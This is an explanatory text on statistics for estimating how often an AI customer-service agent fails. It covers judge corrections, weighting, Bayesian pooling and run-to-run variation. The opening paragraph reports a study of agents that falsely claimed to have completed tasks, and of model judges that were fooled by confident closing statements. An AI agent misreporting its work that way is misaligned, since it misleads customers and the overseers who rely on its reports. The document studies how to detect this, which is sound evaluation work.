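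Advani's results point to the same weakness in natural failures. He studied agents that claimed to have finished a task when the database showed otherwise, and tested five judge models from 2024 and 2025. Given one false success and one real one, the best judge would rate the false one as more suspicious 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When it could flag only a tenth of all runs, it caught 13% of the false successes. A simple classifier based on word frequencies caught 72%, though such classifiers did much worse when trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. Advani attributes the judges' poor results to their taking confident closing sentences as evidence that the work was done. Newer judges may do better, but any model that reads only the conversation could plausibly make the same mistake. The invented shop should use a program to compare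 every promised refund with the payment records, and keep the model judge for matters that can't be checked against records.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If the shop knows how often its judge is wrong, it can correct the result. The judge flags a run either because it catches a real failure, with probability Se · p, or because it raises a false alarm on a good run, with probability (1 − Sp)(1 − p). The share of runs it flags is therefore

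q = Se · p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p).

Solving for p gives

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. It requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity to add up to more than 1, because a judge that flags failed runs no more often than good ones provides no information.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to model judges and add a confidence interval. Suppose the judge has examined n runs, and people have labelled a further m_f failures and m_g good runs to measure Se and Sp. The variance of the estimate, which is the square of its standard error, is then approximately

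[ q(1 − q)/n + p² · Se(1 − Se)/m_f + (1 − p)² · Sp(1 − Sp)/m_g ] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

One simulation used a judge that correctly identified 70% of bad answers and 90% of good ones, with 1,000 judged cases and 200 labelled by people. The 95% intervals corrected for the judge's errors contained the true value about 95% of the time, whereas intervals based on the uncorrected rate almost never did. On real votes between pairs of chatbots, the corrected intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. Intervals of that width may be enough to tell a strong chatbot from a weak one, but they are far too wide to measure a failure rate below 1%.

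### When failures are rare

Suppose the invented agent fails in 0.5% of conversations, and the shop's judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. In 10,000 conversations there are 50 failures, and the judge flags 45 of them. It also flags 2% of the 9,950 good conversations, or 199. That makes 244 flags, a rate of 2.44%, and about four in five are false alarms. The formula converts 2.44% back to 0.5% if the shop knows Se and Sp exactly.

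In practice the shop has to estimate the judge's error rates. Suppose people confirmed that 500 runs were good, and the judge had flagged 10 of them. The estimated false-alarm rate is then 2%, with a 95% interval from roughly 1% to 3.6%. If the true false-alarm rate is 1%, the formula gives p = 1.6%. If it is 3.6%, the formula gives −1.3%, which is impossible. The shop's results are therefore compatible with anything from no failures to three times the actual number.

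Judging more conversations would barely help, because about 94% of the variance comes from uncertainty in Sp. Even with unlimited judged conversations, the shop would need about 15,400 confirmed good runs to estimate p to within 0.25 percentage points, which would take roughly 2,800 hours at 11 minutes each. If people spent those hours reading randomly chosen conversations instead, they could estimate p to within about 0.11 points without any judge. Lee and colleagues derive a formula for when the corrected judge does better than human labels alone, given the same number of labels and unlimited judged runs. At p = 0.5%, the judge would have to be right on more than 99.5% of failures and more than 99.5% of good runs.

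Many published tests of judges are much smaller than this. In *ANCHOR* (2026), for example, a model judge agreed with people on 87 of 100 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 79.0% to 92.2% for its accuracy.

The correction also works only if Se and Sp are the same in the labelled runs and the judged ones. Lee and colleagues stress that the method then works even when the failure rate has changed. But the false-alarm rate of Mohammadi's reply-only judge ranged from 0% to 76% across scenarios, so a different mix of requests would change its overall specificity. The shop should measure its judge's Se and Sp on conversations drawn from its own operational profile.

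### Getting more from a few human labels

A judge is more useful for deciding which conversations people should read. If people can review 500 conversations, the shop could have them check all 244 flagged ones and a random 256 of the other 9,756. It would then weight each failure by one divided by the share of its group that people reviewed, so a failure among the flagged conversations counts once and one among the rest counts about 38 times. This method requires correct reviewers and random selection within each group, but no estimate of Se or Sp.

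The reviewers would find the 45 flagged failures. About seven times out of eight, they would find none of the 5 failures the judge missed, and the estimated failure rate would be 0.45%. Otherwise, they would usually find one, which would raise the estimate to 0.83%. Even if they found none, the failure rate among unflagged conversations could be as high as about 1.2%, since a rate that high could still produce 256 good runs in a row. A cautious upper bound on the overall rate would therefore be about 1.6%, and lowering it would require reviewing more unflagged conversations.

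Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many cheap labels with a few trusted ones in a different way. It takes the judge's flag rate on a large set of runs and subtracts the judge's average error on a random sample that people have also labelled:

estimate = flag rate on the large set − (flag rate on the sample − human failure rate on the sample).

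Suppose the judge flags 2.44% of 10,000 conversations. In a separate random sample of 500, it flags 12 and people find 3 failures, so it overstates the rate by 1.8 percentage points. Subtracting this from 2.44% gives an estimate of 0.64%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) includes a proof that this method is unbiased at any sample size, meaning that its errors average out to zero over repeated samples, even though the method does not estimate the judge's sensitivity (Se) or specificity (Sp) separately.

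Unbiased estimates can still vary widely. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies the judge's labels by a weight λ, where 0 ignores the judge and 1 gives the formula above. With a well-chosen weight, the estimate is at least as precise as one from the human labels alone. For the invented shop the best weight is about 0.18, and the gain is small:

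| Use of 500 human labels (invented figures) | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Measure Sp on 500 good runs and correct the judge's rate, with Se known | 0.73 |
| Prediction-powered inference with a weight of 1 | 0.65 |
| Label 500 random runs and ignore the judge | 0.32 |
| Prediction-powered inference with a weight of 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Review all 244 flagged runs and 256 of the others | 0.15 |

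The audit has the lowest standard error, but that figure doesn't reflect the jumps between 0.45% and 0.83%. Prediction-powered inference would help more if failures were common or false alarms much rarer. The method also depends on how the shop chooses its sample. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications to AI evaluation assume a sampling plan that does not depend on earlier results. A shop that orders extra reviews whenever the numbers look bad would need one of the versions designed for adaptive sampling.

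### Errors that judges share

A shop with few human labels can run several model judges, but Zhao warns that their agreement alone cannot reveal a bias they share. Suppose the invented agent promises refunds within two days when the shop's policy is ten, and neither of two judges has the policy. The judges will agree on every such conversation because both will wrongly pass it.

Running the same judge several times does not solve this. In Mohammadi's test, a majority vote over three verdicts from the same model caught 84% of the planted faults, while a single verdict caught 86%. Using different models may not help either. Advani's five judges came from several companies, but all of them tended to rate a confident false claim of success as more complete than an honest admission of failure, so a vote among them would not have corrected the mistake.

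Planted faults can expose a shared error because the tester knows the right verdict in advance, but they only cover the kinds of failure that somebody thought to plant. For other kinds, the shop needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as payment records, returned parcels and complaints, though many customers never report a failure.

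## How do test results become a failure probability for real use?

The usual way to get from test results to a failure probability is to measure the failure rate in each class of demand and weight it by that class's share of use. Suppose the invented shop has counted a longer log and now puts order questions at 70% of conversations, refunds at 25% and account changes at 5%. It has also replaced its guesses about failure rates with 1,200 test runs, 400 in each class. Every run starts afresh on a different demand, drawn at random from the logged requests in its class. (Running the same demand several times calls for a different calculation.)

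| Class (invented figures) | Share of use | Failures in tests | Failure rate | Contribution to p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order questions | 70% | 2 of 400 | 0.5% | 0.35% |
| Refunds | 25% | 12 of 400 | 3.0% | 0.75% |
| Account changes | 5% | 30 of 400 | 7.5% | 0.38% |
| All | 100% | 44 of 1,200 | 3.7% | 1.5% |

The agent failed in 3.7% of the tests, but its estimated failure rate in real use is 1.5%. The test rate is higher because account changes, which fail more often than other tasks, made up a third of the tests but are a twentieth of the agent's work for customers.

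Write W_k for the share of use in class k, and x_k for the failures in n_k runs. The measured rate is f_k = x_k / n_k, and the estimate is

estimate of p = Σ W_k · f_k.

Its variance is approximately

Σ W_k² · f_k(1 − f_k) / n_k.

For the shop, the standard error is 0.33 percentage points. Order questions contribute 55% of the variance and account changes only 4%, although account changes produced 30 of the 44 failures. An error in the failure rate for order questions shifts the overall estimate more because order questions make up 70% of the conversations.

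This calculation treats the usage shares as known. If the shop estimated them from a random sample of 2,000 conversations, the standard error would rise only from 0.333 to 0.335 points. With 40 conversations, it would be about 0.43 points.

### An interval for a class with two failures

The textbook 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here 0.8% to 2.1%. It assumes that estimates from repeated tests would form a symmetrical bell curve (the normal approximation), which they don't when a class has only two failures. For order questions alone, the formula gives an interval from −0.2% to 1.2%. The lower end is impossible and the upper end is too low, since an agent that fails on 1.5% of order questions would still produce two or fewer failures in 400 runs about 6% of the time.

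The Wilson interval works better. For each candidate failure rate, it calculates the standard error that this rate would imply, and keeps the candidate if the observed rate lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. For order questions it runs from 0.14% to 1.8%. To combine the classes, write u_k for the upper end of each class's interval. The upper end for the whole agent is then

estimate of p + √( Σ W_k² · (u_k − f_k)² ),

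and the lower end follows in the same way from the lower ends. The result is 1.1% to 2.5%. If the shop had decided to launch only when the upper end was below 2.3%, the agent would pass with the normal interval and fail with this one.

### When the tests follow a different mix

Weighting by class is a special case of importance weighting, which also works when testers choose demands one at a time. Let Q(x) be the chance that a tester picks demand x, and P(x) its share of use, as before. Each run gets the weight w(x) = P(x) / Q(x), and the estimate is

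estimate of p = (1/n) · Σ w(x_i) · y_i,

where y_i is 1 if run i failed and 0 if it did not. A demand that testers pick three times as often as customers do counts a third as much, so on average their preferences cancel out.

At the shop, each class received a third of the tests. The weights are therefore 0.70 ÷ ⅓ = 2.1 for order questions, 0.75 for refunds and 0.15 for account changes. The 44 failures add up to 2 × 2.1 + 12 × 0.75 + 30 × 0.15 = 17.7 weighted failures, and 17.7 ÷ 1,200 is again 1.5%.

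Unequal weights usually cost some precision. The standard measure is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted observations that would carry as much information:

effective sample size = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

For these 1,200 runs, the effective sample size is about 720. That figure would be exact if all three classes failed equally often, but it is too low here because the class with the largest weight has the lowest failure rate, so its results vary least. The shop's estimate is as precise as one from about 1,310 runs sampled directly from use. The effective sample size is still useful for spotting extreme weights. If only 20 of the 1,200 runs had been order questions, each would have had a weight of 42, and a single failure among them would have added 3.5 percentage points to the estimate.

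Weights correct only for differences between the tests and real use that the shop has recorded. Suppose half of the refund tests used orders paid with two cards, but only a tenth of real refunds involve such orders, and 10 of the 12 failures came from them. The failure rate is then 5% for two-card refunds and 1% for the others. Refunds as a whole would fail 1.4% of the time in real use, not 3%, and the estimate for the agent would drop from 1.5% to 1.1%. Weights for the three main classes would miss this because the mix of orders is wrong within the refund class.

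Weighting cannot account for a class of conversations that nobody tested, because Q(x) is zero and there are no results to weight. Suppose 2% of conversations are reports of stolen accounts, which the shop left out of its tests, and the other 98% fail at the estimated rate. The overall failure probability could then be anywhere from 1.4%, if the agent fails on none of these reports, to 3.4%, if it fails on all of them. The shop can narrow that range only by testing some of these reports or using evidence from elsewhere.

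Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, state the general requirement that every item must have a known chance above zero of entering the sample. They note that Pinterest uses a weighted estimator of this kind to monitor real traffic. But companies often choose conversations for human review because a customer complained or a reviewer noticed something odd, and then nobody knows how likely each conversation was to be selected.

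To see what happens when evaluators ignore this, the researchers used PRISM, in which people rated every reply they received from a chatbot. They drew samples in which rejected replies were about twice as likely to appear as the rest, then analysed them as if they were random. Larger samples narrowed the 95% intervals but did not remove the bias, so the intervals contained the true average far less than 95% of the time.

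The shop's estimate would be biased in the same way if reviewers were twice as likely to read a failed conversation as a good one. An agent with a failure probability of 1.5% would then appear to fail 3.0% of the time, however many conversations the reviewers read. Prediction-powered inference, which combines a model judge with human labels, would not remove the bias, because its correction would come from the same sample.

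### Deciding where to run the tests

The shop gave each class 400 runs for convenience. To get the smallest standard error from a fixed total, it should make the number of runs in each class proportional to

W_k · √( f_k(1 − f_k) ),

a rule that statisticians call Neyman allocation. A class deserves more runs if it makes up more of the work or if its results vary more.

| Way of dividing 1,200 runs (invented figures) | Order questions | Refunds | Account changes | Standard error, in points |
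|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 400 | 400 | 400 | 0.33 |
| In proportion to use | 840 | 300 | 60 | 0.34 |
| Neyman allocation | 563 | 487 | 150 | 0.30 |

The gain is modest but worthwhile, since the shop would need about 1,440 runs to reach the same standard error if it divided them equally among the classes. Dividing runs in proportion to usage is slightly worse than dividing them equally, because it assigns too many runs to the class that rarely fails.

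To apply the rule, the shop needs failure rates it hasn't measured yet, so it would start with a pilot. If the true failure rate on order questions is 0.5%, a pilot of 100 runs has a 61% chance of showing no failures. If the shop then used a failure rate of zero in the rule, it would run no further tests on order questions, its largest class. It should set a minimum number of tests for every class, or plan with a cautious guess at the failure rate, such as 1%.

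The best allocation of runs also depends on what the estimate is for. The standard error for account changes alone is 2.2 points with 150 runs and 1.3 with 400. A shop that worries about wrongly changed addresses might accept a slightly less precise overall estimate to measure account-change failures more precisely.

More elaborate schemes use the results of earlier models to predict which individual test cases will be most informative, and choose those. Kawano and colleagues cite a comparison in which none of these schemes consistently beat a random subset when the model being tested was more accurate than the earlier models. This is a serious limitation, since people usually want to test a model that is better than the last one.

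### Adding a prior

The estimates so far use only the test results. A Bayesian estimate also uses a prior for the failure rate. The usual choice is the beta distribution, Beta(a, b), which acts like a imaginary failures and b imaginary successes. After x failures in n runs, the updated distribution, called the posterior, is

Beta(a + x, b + n − x), with an average of (a + x) / (a + b + n).

The model is popular because its update is just addition. The table applies the update to the two failures in 400 order questions. The last column gives credible intervals, which contain the true rate with 95% probability if the prior and the model are right.

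| Prior for order questions (invented) | Imaginary failures and runs | Estimate | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rates equally likely | 1 in 2 | 0.75% | 0.15% to 1.8% |
| An earlier version did well | 2 in 400 | 0.50% | 0.14% to 1.1% |
| An earlier version did badly | 20 in 400 | 2.75% | 1.7% to 4.0% |

With the last two priors, half the information comes from an earlier version of the agent. If a software update has since changed how the agent reads orders, that information may be worthless, and the calculation would not show it.

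The posterior also gives a forecast that allows for uncertainty about the failure rate. Based on the first row of the table, the chance that the next 100 order questions all go well is 51%. Putting the average estimate of 0.75% into the formula (1 − p)^n instead gives 47%.

To estimate p for the whole agent, the shop first updates each class separately. It then draws a possible failure rate from each posterior, multiplies each rate by its class's usage share and adds the results. Repeating the draw and the sum many thousands of times gives a distribution for p. With the first prior in every class, the average is 1.7% and the 95% interval runs from about 1.1% to 2.6%, close to the interval built from Wilson's method. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), a guide to small evaluations, mainly recommends methods without priors, but one of its recommended intervals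 is Bayesian.

The approach extends to graded failures. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) replaces the beta distribution with a Dirichlet distribution, so an evaluator can estimate the share of runs in each grade and the average of any score attached to the grades. Its protocol adds runs until the interval is narrow enough. When failures are rare, the interval narrows sooner if the early runs happen to contain few of them, so the rule tends to stop on samples that understate the failure rate. Evaluators who use this rule to save on tests should also set a minimum number of runs.

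A prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely can outweigh the data when there are many classes. Suppose the shop divides its 1,200 runs equally among 72 classes, which are equally common in use and each fail 1.5% of the time. Each class then has about 17 runs and, on average, a quarter of a failure. The prior in effect adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to each class, which raises the average estimate of the agent's failure rate from 1.5% to 6.7%.

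### Sharing information between classes

Partial pooling avoids this problem. It is a compromise between estimating every class separately, which is noisy when a class has few runs, and giving them all the same failure rate, which is wrong if they differ. Statisticians developed a standard version, the Fay–Herriot model, for surveys with few respondents in each area. In its simplest form the estimate for a class is

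γ · (the class's own rate) + (1 − γ) · (the average for all classes), where γ = σ² / (σ² + d).

Here σ² describes how much the true rates vary between classes, and d is the sampling variance of the class's own rate.

Suppose the invented account changes come in several types, whose true failure rates average 7.5% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The shop tested 20 name changes, and 4 failed, a rate of 20%. With only 20 runs, sampling error has a standard deviation of about 5.9 points, so the observed rate gets a weight γ of 0.21 and the pooled estimate is 10%. With 40 failures in 200 runs, γ would be 0.72 and the estimate 16.5%.

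The compromise lowers the average error over all types, but it can be badly wrong about an unusual one. If changes of name really fail 20% of the time, the pooled estimate is only half the true rate. Kawano and colleagues point out that the model's assumptions matter most in the smallest classes, where there are too few results to check them. The shop should also look at the unpooled rates, especially for classes where a failure could hurt someone.

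Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, built a general framework for partial pooling in AI evaluation. They work at the UK AI Security Institute. In some benchmarks a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run, so evaluators may have few results, and the framework is meant to stay reliable even with fewer than 20. Ordinary error bars rely on large-sample approximations that can fail with so few. A simple version of their model for the shop would be

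x_k ~ Binomial(n_k, f_k),

log( f_k / (1 − f_k) ) = β + u_k, with u_k ~ Normal(0, σ²).

The first line treats the failures in each class as the result of independent trials. In the second, β sets the typical failure rate and u_k is how far class k departs from it. The logarithm keeps f_k between 0 and 1 for any β and u_k. Further terms can describe individual tasks, groups of tasks, or how long the model was allowed to reason, and all of them are estimated together.

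The institute wants a full distribution because safety decisions can depend on whether a model crosses a threshold. If a safety policy takes effect when a model gets 25% of a test right, a score of 24.9% is hardly more reassuring than 25.1%. Luettgau and colleagues argue that such decisions should rest on the probability that the true rate is above the threshold.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares the hierarchical model with simple confidence intervals and two forms of bootstrap, a technique that repeats the analysis on resampled data. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical model gave the most stable results. Its estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from the bootstrap that resamples whole groups of tasks. Strong pooling can make an estimate stable but wrong.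 On question-answering benchmarks, however, the hierarchical estimates were also less biased.

Other researchers have since used the approach for related purposes. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses HiBayES to compare evaluations stopped early with the full runs of 2,000 trials. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) applies partial pooling to 29,923 results from 54 models, 9 benchmarks and 13 scaffolds, which are the programs that connect a model to its tools. Its statistical model allows a scaffold's effect to depend on both the language model and the benchmark. This is a reason for the shop to test its own agent instead of borrowing a failure rate from another company that uses the same language model.

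Kawano and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on estimating failure rates by class. They combined a Fay–Herriot model with prediction-powered estimates and tested the combination on a benchmark and on real agent conversations that people had graded. Because they had the outcome of every item, they could draw samples and compare the estimates with the true rates. Pooling across classes improved both the estimates and the intervals, and the intervals contained the true rates about as often as they should. The target was the average over a fixed set of conversations, such as last month's. Applying the result to next month also assumes that the customers and the agent stay much the same.

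### HIP-LLM: usage weights and a set of priors

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues published a method called HIP-LLM in *Reliability Engineering & System Safety* in 2026. It adds usage weights to the hierarchical approach and uses a set of priors instead of one. The name stands for "hierarchical imprecise probability". Imprecise probability means reasoning with a set of distributions when nobody can justify a single one.

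HIP-LLM divides the work into domains, such as coding and reading, and each domain into subdomains. It counts successes where this reference counts failures. If C_ij is the number of successes in N_ij runs in subdomain j of domain i, and θ_ij is the true success rate there, the model is

C_ij ~ Binomial(N_ij, θ_ij),

θ_ij ~ Beta(μ_i ν_i, (1 − μ_i) ν_i),

μ_i ~ Beta(a_i, b_i), and ν_i ~ Gamma(c_i, d_i).

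The second line is where the pooling happens. μ_i is the typical success rate in the domain, and ν_i measures how alike its subdomains are. For given values of both, the updated distribution for a subdomain is

Beta(C_ij + μ_i ν_i, N_ij − C_ij + (1 − μ_i) ν_i).

In effect, the rest of the domain contributes ν_i imaginary runs, of which a share μ_i succeed. Nobody knows μ_i and ν_i exactly, so the third line gives them distributions of their own, which the data then update. (The gamma distribution covers all positive numbers, and here its average is c_i / d_i.)

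The usage weights come next. If Ω_ij is the share of subdomain j within its domain, and W_i the share of domain i in all use, then

s_i = Σ_j Ω_ij · θ_ij and s = Σ_i W_i · s_i.

The failure probability is 1 − s, and the chance of n future tasks without a failure is s^n, averaged over the posterior.

An assessor who cannot justify exact values for a_i, b_i, c_i and d_i gives each one a range. The assessor then runs the calculation for many combinations of values within those ranges and reports the lowest and highest results.

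In a simplified version for the shop, the prior is worth 20 imaginary runs in each class, and the shop is unsure whether to expect failure rates as low as 0.5% or as high as 10%. The band is the range of estimates for the whole agent, from 1.4% with the most optimistic prior to 1.9% with the most pessimistic. With ten times as many test runs and the same measured rates, it would narrow to 1.47% to 1.52%.

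The HIP-LLM paper gives too narrow a range in one of its explanatory examples. A coin lands heads 3 times in 10, and the example considers every Beta(α, β) prior with α and β between 1 and 3. The paper reports a posterior mean for the probability of heads between 0.31 and 0.38, but the correct range is from 4/14, or 0.29 (α = 1, β = 3), to 6/14, or 0.43 (α = 3, β = 1).

HIP-LLM adds a set of priors and a forecast over n tasks to HiBayES. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also present it as an advance because, they say, HiBayES relies on uninformative priors and has no explicit operational profile. The HiBayES paper does not use an explicit operational profile, but users can multiply its results by usage shares, as the HIP-LLM paper does in its own simulation. Luettgau and colleagues also list informative priors among the choices open to a HiBayES analyst.

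It also assumes that domains are independent, so results in one never change the estimate for another. That may be reasonable for coding and law. At the shop, all three classes use the same model and the same order database, so a problem in one may well appear in the others. The paper recommends treating such classes as subdomains of a single domain.

### A simulation with a known answer

To test HIP-LLM against a known answer, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues invented a system with a true success rate of 58.6% and two domains, each with two subdomains. They generated results for it with 100, 500, 1,000 and 300 runs in the four subdomains, and again with ten times as many runs in each.

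They analysed both with three sets of usage weights. The first was the true profile. The second added errors of up to 20% to the true profile, to represent a company's imperfect estimate. The third ignored the profile and used the number of test runs in each subdomain.

They compared HIP-LLM with HiBayES and with two beta models that treat each class separately, one with a uniform prior and one with priors centred on the true rates. The figures below are medians of the posterior distributions. HIP-LLM's figures are ranges because it uses a set of priors, and each prior gives its own median.

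| Runs | Usage weights | Beta, uniform prior | Beta, prior centred on truth | HiBayES | HIP-LLM medians | HIP-LLM 90% band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,900 | Test counts | 57.3% | 57.5% | 57.3% | 57.1–57.5% | 55.3–59.4% |
| 1,900 | Truth with errors | 57.4% | 57.6% | 57.1% | 57.0–57.7% | 54.2–60.5% |
| 1,900 | Truth | 57.8% | 58.0% | 57.5% | 57.4–58.2% | 54.5–61.0% |
| 19,000 | Test counts | 59.1% | 59.1% | 59.1% | 58.6–58.7% | 58.5–59.7% |
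| 19,000 | Truth with errors | 58.9% | 58.9% | 58.9% | 57.5–57.6% | 57.9–59.8% |
| 19,000 | Truth | 59.3% | 59.3% | 59.3% | 57.8–58.0% | 58.3–60.2% |

Every 90% interval contains the true value of 58.6%. With the smaller sample, the medians get closer to the true value as the usage weights improve, except that HiBayES does slightly worse with the imperfect profile than with the test counts. The model with priors centred on the true value does best among those that give a single answer, but the researchers acknowledge that setting those priors required knowing the answer in advance.

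The choice of prior matters much less than chance variation in the test results. With 1,900 runs and the true profile, HIP-LLM's medians differ by 0.8 points across its set of priors, while its 90% band is 6.5 points wide. The beta model with a uniform prior has an interval 5.8 points wide, so allowing for a set of priors adds less than a point to the width.

Ignoring the profile also made the intervals narrower. With the smaller sample, the uniform-prior interval was 3.7 points wide when the weights followed the test counts and 5.8 points wide with the true profile. Weighting by test counts gives the most weight to the subdomains with the most data, which narrows the interval, but the estimate then applies to a mix of tasks that doesn't match real use.

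The results for the larger sample are harder to trust. In the last two rows, HIP-LLM's medians lie below its own 90% band. This is impossible under the paper's definitions, because the band starts at the lowest 5% point of any posterior in the set, and every median must be at least that high. The paper's text also describes the medians of all methods as nearly identical, but HIP-LLM's differ from the others by more than a percentage point in those two rows. Its almost perfect result in the row above is also suspect, because the other methods all gave 59.1%, the middle of HIP-LLM's band, while its own medians are near the bottom.

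Even without these errors, the simulation would be weak evidence, because the paper reports only one set of results for each sample size. A single sample cannot show how often a 90% interval contains the truth. With 19,000 runs, the three single-answer methods were closer to the truth when they ignored the profile than when they used the correct one. That is probably luck, but averaging over a thousand simulated samples would show whether it was.

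### What the band covers

HIP-LLM's band covers disagreement among the priors in the chosen set, and its 90% version also covers chance variation in test results. Neither version covers a prior that the assessor left out, a judge that mislabels runs, or test questions that differ from real requests within a subdomain. The method can treat usage weights as uncertain, but the published bands hold them fixed. This can leave out far more uncertainty than the band covers. For example, GPT-4o's error rate went from 13% to 41% under a different mix of reading tasks.

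The paper recommends the lower end of the range of medians as a worst-case success rate for cautious decisions. This is not nearly cautious enough, because even under the most pessimistic prior in the set, there is a 50% chance that the true rate is below the median. In the simulation with 1,900 runs and the true profile, the recommended worst case is a success rate of 57.4%, while the 90% band extends down to 54.5%. A shop that wants a cautious figure would do better to use the lower end of the 90% band.

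### The published model ranking

HIP-LLM's application to real models has problems of its own. The data came from four benchmarks that stood in for real usage. Multiplying the paper's accuracy scores by its own usage weights gives these overall success rates:

| Model | Success rate from the paper's scores and weights | Ranking in the paper's text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.2% | Highest |
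| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 81.2% | In the lower pair |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79.8% | In the lower pair, typically last |
| GPT-4o | 68.1% | Close second |

In the text, the chance of success on the next task is roughly 80% to 87% for all four models. Based on the scores, however, GPT-4o's is 68%, and the priors are probably too weak to explain the difference. The graphs may come from a different set of results than the table, or one of them may contain mistakes. The researchers have released their code and data, so readers could check. Until someone does, the paper is a poor guide to which of these models is more reliable, although its equations don't depend on the ranking.

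The evaluation also does not show how the method behaves when failures are rare. All four models are now old, and even the best of them failed on almost a fifth of the weighted tasks. The priors in those experiments let a_i and b_i range from 1 to 12, so the most optimistic prior implies an average success rate of 12/13, or a failure rate of 7.7%. That is five times the estimate for the invented agent. The shop would have to choose its own ranges, and with only two failures in its largest class, that choice would visibly affect the result.

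## What do repeated runs of the same task tell you?

In the calculations so far, every test run used a different demand. Testers often run each demand five or ten times instead, because an agent can succeed on a demand once and fail on it an hour later. Repeated runs show how consistently the agent handles each demand, but they improve the estimate of the failure probability less than the same number of runs on different demands would.

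### Why the same request gives different results

One reason repeated runs can differ is that a language model normally chooses each token (a word or part of a word) by a random draw. A setting called temperature controls how often the less likely tokens come up. At temperature zero the program always picks the most likely token, so the same request should produce the same reply every time.

In practice, a model often gives different replies to the same prompt even at temperature zero. In an experiment from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, the open model Qwen3-235B answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different replies. All 1,000 runs began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City".

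The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change the total. With three digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1,000, because rounding removes each 4, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1,010. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and how it splits up its sums depends on the batch's size, so a reply can depend on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines found that the usual calculations repeat exactly when the batch stays the same, contrary to many engineers' belief that the variation came from the unpredictable order in which a chip's parallel processors finish. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also names changing batch sizes as the largest source of the variation.

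Rounding matters most when two tokens are almost equally likely. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that numerical variation is negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1, and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Variation also depends on the number format. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the probability of the top token varied roughly five to eleven times as much in BF16, a common 16-bit format, as in FP16, which keeps more digits.

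Engineers can remove the effect by making the server add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With that change, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical, but in a separate speed test the server took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that output for a whole batch fell 56% when one request in it needed exact repeatability. This may be why operators mostly keep the method for debugging. Fixing the random seed, which makes the program repeat its random draws, slows the server less. But *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls only the sampling and doesn't remove the batch effects.

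Agents also vary between runs because their tools return different results. A search may return new pages, or the payment system may time out in one run and work in the next. Small differences then grow, since each step depends on everything before it. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents on 500 software repairs, ten times for each combination of three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings, for 60,000 runs in all. Two runs on the same repair often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and went on to try different solutions.

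The share of repairs that an agent completed differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst rounds. Setting the temperature to zero never reduced this variation, and one agent, DeepSWE-preview, completed only 20.4% of repairs at zero, compared with 31.4% at temperature 1. If a company tests an agent at temperature zero and deploys it at another setting, the failure rate it measures may not match the rate in real use.

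Newer agents' scores still vary between runs of the same tasks. *Accelerate Bench* (November 2026) tested eight agents on making programs faster, with three rounds for each agent. The best agent, Hy4-Preview, scored 34.6%, 32.7% and 40.2%. Results on individual tasks varied more than the overall scores, because gains on some tasks cancelled losses on others.

### Two agents that fail equally often

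Suppose the shop is choosing between two agents that both fail 2% of the time. Agent A fails every time on the same 2% of demands and never on the rest. Agent B has a 2% chance of failing on each demand.

A tester draws n demands from the operational profile and runs each one k times. Chance affects the result through which demands the tester draws and through what the agent does in each run. Write σ_b² for the variance of the failure chance f(x) between demands, and σ_w² for the average of f(x)(1 − f(x)), which is the variance between runs of the same demand. Then

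variance of the measured failure rate = σ_b² / n + σ_w² / (nk).

Extra runs shrink only the second term. With 100 demands and ten runs of each, the two agents compare as follows.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between demands, σ_b² | 0.0196 | 0 |
| Variance within demands, σ_w² | 0 | 0.0196 |
| Standard error of the failure rate | 1.4 points | 0.44 points |
| Effective sample size | 100 | 1,000 |
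| Chance that all 1,000 runs succeed | 13% | 2 in a billion |
| Chance that a random demand succeeds ten times running | 98% | 82% |
| Failure rate if the shop detects each failure and retries once | 2% | 0.04% |

The effective sample size comes from

nk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²).

For agent A, ρ is 1, so nine of every ten runs repeat a result the tester already has. There is a 13% chance that the 100 demands include none that the agent fails, in which case all thousand runs will succeed. The chemical study by Tunctürk and colleagues, which ran nine substances ten times each, has an effective sample size between 9 and 90.

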